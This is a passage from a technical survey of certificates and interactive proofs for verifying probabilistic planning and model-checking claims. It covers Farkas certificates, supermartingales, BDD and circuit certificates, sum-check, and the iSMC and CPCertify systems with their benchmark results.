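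When the claim is that some policy does well, the same action must pass both tests. Suppose the breakable robot can also wait at the door, which leaves its state unchanged. A dishonest prover sends the values 1 for the door, 7/8 for the room and 0 for broken. Waiting keeps the door's average at 1 but can't lower the rank. Pushing can lower the rank, but its average is only 15/16. Neither action passes both tests, so a verifier that allowed a different action for each test would accept the false claim that some policy succeeds with probability 1.

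The prover doesn't have to send the policy. The verifier can find a suitable one by choosing, in each state, an action that passes both tests.

### Farkas certificates

In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) had earlier developed certificates from Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them gives an obvious contradiction. The conditions on x are linear inequalities, so the multipliers can certify that no x proves a given bound.

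To certify that some policy does well, the prover sends a multiplier for each state and action, which can be read as the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. For the breakable robot without waiting, the multipliers are 16/7 for pushing and 8/7 for lifting. The verifier checks that the robot acts in each state no more often than it arrives there. Three-quarters of the lifts succeed, so the success probability is ¾ · 8/7 = 6/7.

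These certificates also help explain a result. Funke and colleagues show how to use one to extract a part of the model that is enough to prove the bound. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete, even in models without loops or choices.

The main restriction is that, under every policy, each state must be able to reach either the goal or a designated failure state. The failure state has value 0 by definition, so sending 1 for every state doesn't work for the breakable robot. But a robot that can wait at the door forever violates the restriction. A prover could then send 6/7 for the door and the room and pass the test for "every policy succeeds with probability at least 6/7", although a robot that always waits never succeeds.

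When a model has a set of states among which an agent could move forever, Funke and colleagues first merge those states. The verifier then has to trust or check the merging. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the merging by using at most one ranking function per certificate.

### Producing certificates with Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificate generation to Storm. One method, exact policy iteration, uses exact fractions to solve the equations for a policy, improves the policy, and repeats. Its final values meet the conditions for both upper and lower bounds, but the fractions can become very long.

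The other method, interval iteration, applies B repeatedly to two sets of numbers. One starts at 0 for every non-goal state and rises, and the other starts at 1 and falls. After Storm merges states where an agent could stay forever, both sets approach the true probabilities. With exact arithmetic, the numbers would form valid certificates at every stage. But Storm uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and an error in the last digit can violate an inequality that a certificate must satisfy.

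There are two remedies. Safe rounding rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Smoothing moves each number only part of the way to its new value, which leaves some slack in the inequalities. The table shows results for 447 benchmark problems from the conference version of the paper, *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025). Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, and had to bring the upper and lower bounds within a relative difference of one in a million.

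| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, 90% smoothing | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and 5% smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Ordinary interval iteration produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. A tiny rounding error is enough to fail an exact check, so an invalid certificate doesn't mean the probabilities were badly wrong. Exact policy iteration and the version with both remedies often succeeded on different problems, and together certified 396 of the 447 (89%).

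Producing a certificate typically made exact policy iteration up to twice as slow, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute. Those with more than ten million usually timed out, and a model with just 24 true/false variables has more than 16 million.

### A verified checker

A bug in the checker could make it accept a false certificate. The Isabelle proof by Chatterjee and colleagues therefore covers the checking algorithm as well as the conditions. The resulting checker uses exact fractions. It usually takes a few seconds for models with up to 100,000 states and less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million. It spends much of that time reading the files.

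The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the files or the part of Storm that turns a short model description into a full list of states. An error in either could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

The alternative is to verify the solver itself. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this for interval iteration in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their proof extends down to low-level code and covers rounding, and their program is competitive with leading unverified tools. But the verifier must run the solver itself or trust that someone else did, whereas the verifier can check a certificate from any source.

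### Infinite and continuous state spaces

If a robot's position can be any real number, the prover can't list a value for each state. It can instead send a formula or a neural network that computes the values.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use reach-avoid supermartingales. These certify that a policy reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. The function V is never negative and meets three conditions:

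- V is at most 1 at every possible starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ) and the policy has not reached the goal, V falls in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises in expectation has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K. Since the quantity is at least K = 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state, the chance of entering one is at most 1 − ρ. The steady fall in its expected value also ensures that the policy can't run forever without either reaching the goal or raising the quantity to K.

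For the breakable robot with ρ = 0.8, V can be 1 at the door, 0.85 in the room, 0 after delivery and 5 if the robot is broken. The expected next value is 0.925 from the door and 0.75 from the room, so V falls by at least 0.075 in expectation from either state.

In a continuous space, the verifier divides the states into small cells and tests one point in each. It requires V to fall there by an extra margin, which depends on how steeply V can change and is large enough to ensure that V also falls in the rest of the cell. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe states, so the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues reduce this problem by working with the logarithm of V, which only has to rise to about 14.

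A neural network is trained to represent this logarithm. When the verifier finds a cell that fails, it either divides the cell further or returns the point as a training example. The training needs no guarantees, because the certificate's validity depends only on the final check. However, training also adjusts the policy, so the certified policy may differ from the one the prover started with.

On four tasks with two-dimensional states, the method certified a 99.9999% probability of success in an average of 42 to 175 seconds. A version without the improvements could not reliably certify more than 80% on three of the tasks within 30 minutes, and on one of these it failed even at 80%. With three dimensions, the full method reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number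 of cells in one dimension but multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error and often also produces a value function, which gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with suitable rewards, the value function of a policy that succeeds with probability 1 contains a supermartingale certificate.

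In the original Parcel robot, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step after delivering the parcel, and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%. The values are then about 6.77 at the door, 8.27 in the room and 10 after delivery. Subtracting them from 10 gives 3.23, 1.73 and 0. These numbers fall by at least 0.75 in expectation at each step until delivery, which proves that the expected time to delivery from the door is at most 4.3 steps, compared with the true figure of 4.

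The theorem covers continuous spaces if the expected time to the goal is bounded. But Abate and colleagues tested it only on a finite grid, with values computed by solving the equations. Values learned by trial and error are approximate, so a verifier would still have to check them. The theorem also doesn't apply to policies that succeed with probability below 1, such as 6/7.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

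A certificate can cover a range of probabilities. If each push of the original Parcel robot works with an unknown probability of at least 1/4, the values 20/3, 8/3 and 0 form a ranking supermartingale for every such probability. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate the search for such certificates by treating each unknown number as a state variable that never changes. They tested their algorithms, which need models that polynomials can describe, on random walks.

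If the real probabilities fall outside the assumed range, a monitor may detect the mismatch during use. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is modelled as slipping backwards on a quarter of its steps. Under the model, the robot's distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, but an unmodelled slope makes it slip more often.

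The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each step that the distance will fall by less than the certificate requires. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at 100 units with at most a 1% risk of ever giving a false one. It only observes the states that the robot visits, so a run without an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid elsewhere.

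## When certificates grow too large to read

The numerical certificates above give a value for every state, and so do invariants and ranking functions if the prover writes them out in full. But a model with 40 true/false variables has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². For models of this size, the prover needs a shorter way to describe a set of states and their ranks, and the verifier has to check that description without listing every state.

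### Tables, diagrams and circuits

Suppose the 40 variables describe 20 switches and 20 lamps. Bulbs can fail at any time, and the invariant is that a lamp is lit only if its switch is on. This allows three of the four combinations for each pair, so the invariant contains 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion.

A table needs one row for each of these states. Each row uses five bytes for the state and one for its rank, so the table takes up 21 gigabytes. To check a row, the verifier works out the possible next states and looks them up. At a million rows per second, checking the whole table takes about an hour. If the invariant contained all 2⁴⁰ states, the table would take up 6.6 terabytes and the check would take almost 13 days.

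A binary decision diagram (BDD) tests one variable at a time in a fixed order, with a separate branch for each value. Its size can depend heavily on the order. If each lamp comes right after its switch, the invariant needs two nodes per pair, or 40 in all. If all the switches come before all the lamps, the diagram needs a separate path for each set of switches that could be off, and it grows to about two million nodes.

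The verifier can check a BDD without listing the states in it. Combining two diagrams takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes, and testing whether two diagrams are equal takes a single comparison (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026, *iSMC*). If there aren't too many ranks, the prover can send one diagram for each. If it also says which outcome makes progress in each state, the verifier can check one outcome at a time and never has to combine more than a few diagrams. In tests by Eriksson and colleagues, checking time grew only a little faster than certificate size.

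Some sets have no small BDD under any variable order. Eriksson and colleagues give the example of invariants made of many rules of the form "these two variables are never both true". They send a separate small diagram for each rule instead. To check that an action preserves a rule, the verifier then needs to assume that at most one of the rules held before the action.

A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The lamp invariant needs 59 gates. A circuit can compute the same function as a table or a BDD with little increase in size, and it is sometimes exponentially smaller. For example, Bryant proved in 1991 that a BDD for the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables. A circuit for long multiplication grows only with the square of the length.

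| Form | Lamp invariant | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 3.5 billion rows | Proportional to the number of rows |
| BDD | 40 nodes, or two million in a bad order | Polynomial in the size of the diagrams |
| Circuit | 59 gates | coNP-complete |

### Why circuits are hard to check

The verifier can quickly evaluate a circuit on any one state, but the conditions on a certificate must hold in every state, so checking them is a coNP problem.

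Checking the certificate is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any logical formula φ, we can build a model from its variables and one more, called done. The only action makes done true, which is the goal. The prover puts every state in the invariant, and gives rank 1 to non-goal states where φ is true and rank 0 to all other states. The action always leads to a state of rank 0, so from a non-goal state it lowers the rank exactly when φ is true there. The certificate is therefore valid exactly when φ is true under every assignment, and deciding that is coNP-complete. The policy obviously works, so all the difficulty comes from the certificate.

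Hard problems often have easy instances, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can look for a violating state. In the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition, entrants had to prove that circuit designs could never reach a bad state, whatever signals they received. Each proof, or certificate, was a circuit containing an invariant, and the checker turned it into five problems for a SAT solver. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, report that the certificates were on average 1.74 times the size of the designs. The winning program solved 248 of the 319 problems, and checking its answers added 34% to its running time.

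Checking a certificate can still take much longer than the original analysis. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a certificate that the winning program produced in about 14 minutes but an older solver could not check in ten hours.

A reliable check makes it safe to use a prover that nobody understands. In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a hardware-checking program. The system discards any version, however fast, that gives an answer without a valid certificate or failing run.

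The prover can also do the solver's work and send the result. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* defines the invariant as a circuit whose gates test weighted sums, such as "at least two of these three variables are true". The prover attaches proofs that the start is in the invariant, that no action leads out of it, and that it contains no goal state reached below the claimed cost. Each proof step follows a simple rule, such as adding two inequalities, so the verifier can check it quickly. The certificate is still a single message, but the attached proofs may be very long.

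### Limits on short certificates

If every true claim of some kind had a certificate of polynomial length, one could decide such claims by guessing a certificate and checking it. Most complexity theorists doubt the three consequences of this shown in the table, two of which were mentioned earlier.

| Claim | Check of the certificate | Consequence if every true claim had a short certificate |
|---|---|---|
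| Universal success within h steps | Polynomial time | NP = coNP |
| Strong cyclic success | Polynomial time | NP = PSPACE |
| Strong cyclic success | coNP, as for circuits | PSPACE = Σ₂ᴾ |

The first two rows apply to any possible format, but they don't give a minimum length for the certificates. Czerner and colleagues write that certificates have exponential length in the worst case unless NP = coNP, but assuming NP ≠ coNP rules out only polynomial length.

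All three limits are conditional. If P equalled NP, coNP would also equal NP, and the verifier could check universal success within h steps without a certificate. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, so nobody has proved that these claims ever need long certificates. Limits on a particular format can be unconditional, as Bryant's result on BDDs is.

Even when a short invariant exists, the prover may struggle to find it. In *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) studied invariants made of clauses, each requiring at least one of several variables to have a given value. They proved that deciding whether a model has such an invariant of polynomial length is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

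In one example, a binary number starts at zero and grows by an arbitrary even amount at each step. It stays even, so its digits can never all be ones. A second group of variables determines which of the stored digits is the lowest. With 20 digits, the invariant "the lowest digit is 0" takes 20 short clauses, but a search that excludes one state at a time would have to exclude about ten million states.

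### Long plans without short descriptions

Compression has a similar limit when the object to describe is a long sequence of actions. Even in a model without uncertainty, the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, asked whether every solvable model of this kind has at least one plan that a small program can describe. The answer depends on what the program has to do:

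- **Random access.** Given a number i, the program outputs the i-th action in polynomial time. If every solvable model had a plan with such a program of polynomial size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.
- **Sequential access.** The program outputs the actions in order, taking polynomial time for each. Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable model has a plan with such a program. But if every model did, and checking the programs were a problem in the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would contain PSPACE and collapse.

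The proof of the random-access result uses, for each n, a model whose only plan works through every 3-SAT formula with n variables. For each formula, the plan tries all assignments and then takes one of two actions, depending on whether it found a solution. The position of this action in the plan is easy to calculate, so a small random-access program for the plan could be used to look up whether any 3-SAT formula of that size is satisfiable. By a theorem of Karp and Lipton, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

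A simple sequential program can generate the same plan by simulating the model and outputting the only action possible at each point. The plan also has a short policy, "take the only possible action", so the theorem doesn't show that policies must be long. Bäckström and Jonsson cite a separate result that policies can't in general be compact, efficient and correct all at once.

The theorem matters to a verifier when the proof is a long run, such as one that shows a policy isn't strong cyclic. The prover may not have a short program that lets the verifier jump to any step of the run.

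### Combining a circuit with sum-check

The following protocol uses sum-check to check a circuit certificate. It is a derivation from the earlier results and not a published system.

1. The prover sends three circuits. For a state s, I(s) is 1 if s is in the invariant, r(s) is the rank of s in binary, and c(s) is the number of an outcome that lowers the rank.
2. The verifier evaluates I on the starting state and rejects if the result is 0.
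3. The verifier writes a formula V(s, e), which is true if state s and outcome number e violate a condition. This means that s is in the invariant and is not a goal state, and that at least one of the following holds:
   - The agent can't use the policy's action in s.
   - Outcome e leads out of the invariant.
   - Outcome e is c(s), but the rank doesn't fall.
4. Both parties turn V into a polynomial, using one auxiliary variable for each gate.
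5. They run sum-check on the claim that V is true for exactly zero pairs (s, e), modulo a prime larger than the number of pairs.

The circuit c keeps the formula short. Without it, V would have to confirm that no outcome lowers the rank, which takes a copy of r for every outcome. An action that changes many variables independently can have exponentially many outcomes.

In Parcel robot, suppose a prover wrongly gives rank 1 to both the door and the room. Let x be 0 at the door and 1 in the room, and let e = 1 mean that the action works. In both places, c names this outcome. A successful push from the door leads from rank 1 to rank 1, so V is true only when x = 0 and e = 1, and its polynomial is (1 − x)e. The polynomial's values over the four combinations of x and e add up to 1, so the prover's claim of zero is false. With the correct ranks of 2, 1 and 0, no pair violates a condition.

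If a policy isn't strong cyclic, every certificate for it has at least one violation, whatever circuits the prover sends. The prover's claim of zero violations is then false, and it passes only if the random numbers in sum-check happen to hide the error.

Suppose a model has 40 variables and four outcomes per action, and that V has 1,958 gates, which makes 2,000 variables in total. Suppose also that V's polynomial has degree at most 6 in each variable. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the prover sends 14,000 numbers, or about 110 kilobytes, and the soundness error is below 10⁻¹⁴. The prover's work can still be exponential. Although the total is zero, the polynomials the prover has to send are usually nonzero, because they also take values at inputs other than 0 and 1.

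### When a short circuit exists

The method is most useful for a policy that runs for a very long time but whose progress is easy to describe. For example, a policy might count through all 2³⁰⁰ settings of 300 switches, where each attempt to move on may fail and leave the switches unchanged. The invariant contains every state, and the rank is the number of settings still to come, which a circuit can calculate by flipping every bit of the current setting. V needs a few thousand variables, so sum-check takes a few thousand rounds, whereas the path formula for a model of this size would take more than 36 billion rounds.

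The same approach also works for numerical certificates if a small circuit can compute the values as fractions with few digits and each action has few outcomes. The verifier can then write the weighted averages into V.

Unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᴾ, some strong cyclic policies have no short circuit certificate. For these, a single prover has to use the slower protocols for PSPACE. With two provers that cannot communicate with each other, the certificate can remain an exponentially long table, because the verifier only samples it. Plans with a polynomial step limit need none of these methods, because sum-check can count the failures of the unrolled plan directly.

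### Why a few rounds are not enough

Sum-check takes one round per variable, which makes 2,000 rounds in the 40-variable example. The prover can handle several variables at once by sending a polynomial in all of them, but its messages then grow quickly. With three variables per round, there are 667 rounds, and each message has up to 7³ = 343 numbers. With ten variables per round, there are 200 rounds, and each message has up to 7¹⁰ numbers, or about 282 million.

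Checking circuit certificates is coNP-complete, so probably no protocol can check all of them in only a few rounds. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every coNP problem had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. In *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, Selman and Sengupta (2004) showed that if every coNP problem had an interactive proof whose number of rounds is bounded by a power of log n, where n is the length of the input, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The exponential hierarchy is the counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy for exponential time.

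Both results use the fact that the prover and verifier can swap the order of their messages. Suppose the prover sends b bits and the verifier then flips its coins. If the verifier repeats its test about b times, its error for any one message becomes much smaller than 2⁻ᵇ. A single set of coin flips is then likely to give the right answer for all 2ᵇ possible messages at once, so the verifier can safely announce its coin flips before the prover sends its message.

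Each swap multiplies the number of coin flips by about b. Repeated swaps turn an m-message protocol into a two-message protocol with about bᵐ⁻¹ coin flips. This number is polynomial if m is fixed, and still far below exponential if m is a power of log n. If m grows in proportion to n, as in sum-check, the number is exponential and the argument no longer rules anything out. Selman and Sengupta's theorem also doesn't rule out protocols in between, such as one with √n rounds.

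These limits apply to proofs that are sound against every prover. Arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, can avoid them.

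## Interactive checking in working software

Textbook provers work from a complete truth table, so a formula with 60 variables takes them at least 2⁶⁰ steps, even if a good solver could settle it in a second. Since 2023, a group centred on the Technical University of Munich has built faster provers from methods that solvers already use.

Esparza, in *Making IP=PSPACE practical for Automated Reasoning*, illustrates the need for interactive checking with a customer who pays a cloud server $10 to find out whether a formula can be true. The server searches for a while, finds no solution and answers that there is none. When the customer asks for a certificate, the server offers a 10-terabyte proof for another $10. The customer can't check a proof of that size, so the server offers to check it for $20.

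Honest mistakes are also a risk. Esparza points to an algorithm from 1995 that popular verification tools such as SPIN had adopted. In 2019 it turned out to be incorrect.

### Decision diagrams as polynomials

The faster provers use binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Besides a true/false function, a BDD also describes a polynomial. Its two end points have the values 0 and 1. If a node tests x, and the polynomials below its two branches are p₀ and p₁, the node's polynomial is

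(1 − x) · p₀ + x · p₁.

The BDD for Three coins has three nodes:

| Node tests | If 0 | If 1 | Polynomial | Value at (10, 7, 4), modulo 101 | Value with every variable at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | Fail | Succeed | x₃ | 4 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | Fail | Go to x₃ | x₂x₃ | 28 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | Go to x₂ | Succeed | x₁ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃ | 61 | 5/8 |

The last polynomial is P from the sum-check example, and 61 is the value the verifier calculated there. The prover can evaluate the polynomial at any point by visiting each node once.

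The final column gives the success probability. The polynomial has degree 1 in each variable, so setting a variable to ½ averages over its two possible values. This turns a claim about a count into a claim about one value of the polynomial. The averaging also works in a finite field. Modulo 101, for example, ½ is 51, because 2 · 51 = 102 ≡ 1.

### How a solver can act as the prover

In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard and colleagues use this in a protocol called CPCertify, which proves how many assignments make a circuit true. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuit can have gates that set a variable to 0 or 1. These gates can express quantifiers, since "there is an x that makes φ true" means that φ is true with x = 0 or with x = 1. Degree reduction follows each AND or OR gate, as in the protocol for quantified formulas.

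A BDD-based solver works from the inputs to the output and computes a diagram for each gate. Each diagram gives the prover its gate's polynomial after all degree reductions. But the prover also needs the polynomials from before and during the reductions. Some of these have degree 2, so no ordinary BDD can represent them.

Couillard and colleagues found that the solver also passes through these polynomials while it combines two diagrams. Consider the formula "x and (x or y)", whose polynomial before any reduction is x(x + y − xy). The solver starts with one pending task, combining the diagrams for "x" and "x or y", and splits it by the value of x. The result is 0 if x is 0 and 1 if x is 1, so the solver creates a node that tests x and leads to 0 or 1. The polynomial of this node is x.

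Splitting a task p on x produces (1 − x) · p(0) + x · p(1), which is the formula for degree reduction. An extended BDD is a diagram that may still contain pending tasks. The polynomial of a pending AND is the product of its two diagrams' polynomials. The solver gets every polynomial the prover needs by recording the extended BDDs that arise along the way.

The prover's total time is therefore proportional to the solver's. For a circuit with n variables and G gates, the verifier's time grows as n²G, and the soundness error is at most 4nG/q for a prime q.

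Couillard and colleagues built this into a BDD library called blic and tested it on 172 quantified formulas, with a ten-minute limit for each. Their solver solved 96 of them, compared with 87 to 98 for three established solvers. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as computing the BDDs, and the soundness error was never above 10⁻⁸·⁹, or about one in 800 million.

Another experiment compared blic with PGBDDQ, a BDD-based solver that writes conventional proofs, on formulas about a domino game. For the largest formulas, blic needed 25 seconds, the two sides exchanged about 132 mebibytes, and the verifier took about one second. PGBDDQ needed over 80 minutes and produced proofs of about 7.3 gibibytes, which took at least 85 minutes to check. Part of the time difference is due to PGBDDQ and its checker running in Python, which is slow for such work.

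CPCertify can also certify the success probability of a plan with a step limit. The unrolled plan becomes a circuit whose inputs are the random bits and whose gates serve as the auxiliary variables. The implementation uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, which is large enough to count successes for up to 60 random bits.

### Strong cyclic success as a temporal property

A model checker is a program that decides whether a system has a stated property, such as never reaching a bad state. Czerner and colleagues extended blic's approach to build iSMC, the first model checker that proves its answers interactively. Its users state properties in computation tree logic (CTL), which combines A ("on all runs") or E ("on some run") with G ("at every point") or F ("at some point").

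The property AG EF goal therefore means that, at every point of every run, some continuation reaches the goal. This is the definition of a strong cyclic policy, so iSMC can check one if the policy is part of the system it receives. The system's states are the states of the planning model, plus the policy's memory if it has any. Its steps are the possible outcomes of the action the policy chooses.

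In CTL, runs never end, so every state needs a next state. Each goal state therefore leads back to itself, as does any state where the agent can't carry out the policy's action. The agent can't reach the goal from a state where it is stuck, so such a state correctly counts against the policy.

Parcel robot needs two variables, room and done:

| Place | room | done | Next value of room | Next value of done |
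|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| In the room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Delivered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encoding omits the probabilities, which don't affect whether a policy is strong cyclic. The property to check, AG EF done, is true. The stricter property AF done, which requires every run to deliver the parcel, is false because the robot could push forever.

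### The solver's trace

A solver can check AG EF done with two backward searches. The first finds all the states from which the robot can deliver the parcel. The second finds all the states from which the robot can reach a state outside that set. The property is true if the second search doesn't find the start state.

Let Pre(C) be the set of states with at least one possible next state in C. For Parcel robot, the searches go as follows:

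| Operation | Result | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ = done | Delivered | |
| C₁ = C₀ or Pre(C₀) | Delivered, room | C₁ differs from C₀ |
| C₂ = C₁ or Pre(C₁) | Every state | C₂ differs from C₁ |
| C₃ = C₂ or Pre(C₂) | Every state | C₃ equals C₂, so stop |
| B₀ = not C₃ | Empty | |
| B₁ = B₀ or Pre(B₀) | Empty | B₁ equals B₀, so stop |
| Start and B₁ | Empty | The result is empty |

Each Cₖ contains the unused state and the states within k steps of the goal, so the first search finds a ranking function as it runs.

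If a failed lift could break the robot, the broken state would never enter the C sets, so it would be in B₀. The second search would work back from it to the room and then to the door. The start would be in the final set, so the property would be false.

The prover sends only the first and last columns of the table, which iSMC calls the execution trace. It doesn't send the sets, whose diagrams might be enormous. A conventional BDD certificate would have to include some of these sets.

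True assertions prove the claim only if the trace follows the right algorithm for the right model and property. The verifier can confirm this without computing any diagrams, by stepping through the algorithm and using the assertions to decide when each search stops. It must then check that the assertions are true, using a protocol called TraceCert.

### Checking the trace one gate at a time

TraceCert turns the trace into a circuit with a gate for each basic operation. Pre(C) becomes a small circuit that renames the variables of C to stand for the next state, combines the result with the rules for possible steps, and uses quantifiers to express that a suitable next state exists. Like CPCertify, TraceCert then adds degree reductions so that each gate's polynomial has degree 1 in each variable.

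The verifier first replaces the assertions with claims about single values:

- **Two sets are equal.** The verifier picks a random point and asks for the value of both polynomials there. The values must match. If the sets differ, their true polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most n/q, where n is the number of variables.
- **Two sets differ.** The prover names a point where the polynomials have different values and gives both values.

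The verifier then works through the gates from the outputs to the inputs. If there are several claims about a gate, it first merges them into one. To do this, it takes each variable in turn, asks for the gate's polynomial along that variable at each of the claimed points, checks the answers against the claims, and sets the variable to the same random value in all the points. By the end the points are identical, so the claimed values must be equal.

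The next step depends on the type of gate. Suppose the verifier has a single claim about C₁ in the Parcel robot trace. The polynomial of C₁ is room + done − room · done, which equals −7, or 94 modulo 101, at room = 5 and done = 3. C₁ is the OR of C₀ and Pre(C₀), followed by degree reductions. The example leaves out the reduction in room because it changes nothing here.

1. **Degree reduction in done.** The verifier asks for the polynomial of the OR gate before the reduction, with room = 5 and done left open as d. The prover sends 4d² − 8d + 5, which equals 5 at d = 0 and 1 at d = 1. The verifier checks that (1 − 3) · 5 + 3 · 1 = −7. It then draws a new random value for done, 8, at which the polynomial equals 197, or 96 modulo 101.
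2. **The OR gate.** The verifier asks for the values of C₀ and Pre(C₀) at room = 5 and done = 8. The prover sends 8 and 74. The verifier checks that 8 + 74 − 8 · 74 = −510, which is 96 modulo 101.
3. **The inputs.** C₀ is just the variable done, so the verifier can see for itself that its value is 8. The claim that Pre(C₀) has the value 74 passes to the gates that compute Pre(C₀).

The verifier asks no questions for the two remaining kinds of gate. If a gate sets a variable to 0 or 1, the verifier makes the same change to the point. If a gate renames a variable, the verifier moves that variable's value to the old name.

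In the end, all the claims concern constants or single variables. The verifier checks these itself and accepts if they are all true. For a trace with N operations, the soundness error is at most

(4nN + n)/q.

With 1,000 variables, ten million operations and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

### A version that saves memory

BDD software normally saves memory by deleting diagrams once it has used them. With TraceCert, the prover has to keep every diagram until the solver finishes, because the solver works from inputs to outputs and the protocol works in the opposite direction.

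Czerner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, TraceCertRev, which checks each gate soon after the solver has computed it. The verifier picks one random value for each variable at the start and uses it throughout. The prover has then already seen the random number when it sends the polynomial that the verifier will test with it. As in the Three coins example, a dishonest prover can choose a false polynomial that passes every check.

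TraceCertRev is sound only if the prover keeps no memory of earlier questions. Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable when the prover may be faulty but isn't malicious. A bug is unlikely to make the prover tailor an answer to a number from an earlier question. They also suggest that, if the prover's code is public, the verifier could analyse it to confirm that the prover stores nothing between questions. But a customer who doesn't trust a server can't be sure it is running the published code, and so needs TraceCert, which uses more memory.

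### Test results

Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on hardware designs, not plans. They used 53 problems from the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, all of which iSMC could finish within 15 minutes. The results therefore show the resources certification takes when iSMC succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

| Measurement | Result | Version of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's longest time | 3.6 seconds | Not stated |
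| Verifier compared with prover | 33.4 times faster on average | Not stated |
| Prover compared with solver alone | 2 times as long on average | Not stated |
| Solver compared with NuSMV | 5.84 times slower on average | None, as this compares solving only |
| iSMC compared with CPCertify and blic | 2.26 times faster on average, with 16.12 times less memory | TraceCertRev |

With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the error never exceeded 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in four million.

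NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't certify its answers, outperforms iSMC mainly because it uses the relational product, an operation that combines an AND with the quantifiers that follow it. iSMC has to carry out these steps separately because nobody has yet found a way to certify the combined operation directly.

The gain over CPCertify and blic comes partly from using less computation to handle equality and renaming, which are common in model checking. It also comes from a shared store of earlier results, so the solver doesn't repeat work. For the slowest problems, the speed-up reached a factor of 73.

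The verifier's speed advantage over the prover varies because the verifier's running time depends on the number of operations in the trace, while the prover's also depends on the size of the diagrams. When a trace had many operations on small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover.

### Policies that produce long traces

The number of operations in a trace depends on how many rounds the backward searches take. For the car with spare tyres, this number grows only in proportion to the length of the road, while the number of reachable states grows exponentially. The trace therefore stays short, and the verifier doesn't need a neat description of the invariant.

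But a policy that counts through all the settings of 300 switches starts 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps from its goal. The first search moves back one step per round, so the trace would be far too long to send. The short circuit certificate described earlier suits this policy much better.

Another option is to compute the pairs of states that are one step apart, then two, then four, and so on, which is the path-halving idea from the PSPACE protocol. Czerner and colleagues note that the trace then always has polynomial length, so the verifier would run in polynomial time for every policy. However, the solver is much less efficient, because it has to store a relation between pairs of states instead of a set of states.

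The same technique can certify any algorithm that runs on iSMC's BDD library. This could include a planner like Jensen and Veloso's, which also searches backwards with BDDs. A trace of the planner's run could then prove, with a single prover, that no strong cyclic policy exists. The trace may be exponentially long, so this doesn't contradict the earlier doubts about such proofs.

### Proofs from SAT solvers

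For some claims, a SAT solver works better than BDDs, which can use too much memory. A plan succeeds on every outcome within h steps exactly when the formula describing a failing run is unsatisfiable, meaning no assignment makes it true. Similarly, a circuit certificate is valid if the formula describing a violation is unsatisfiable.

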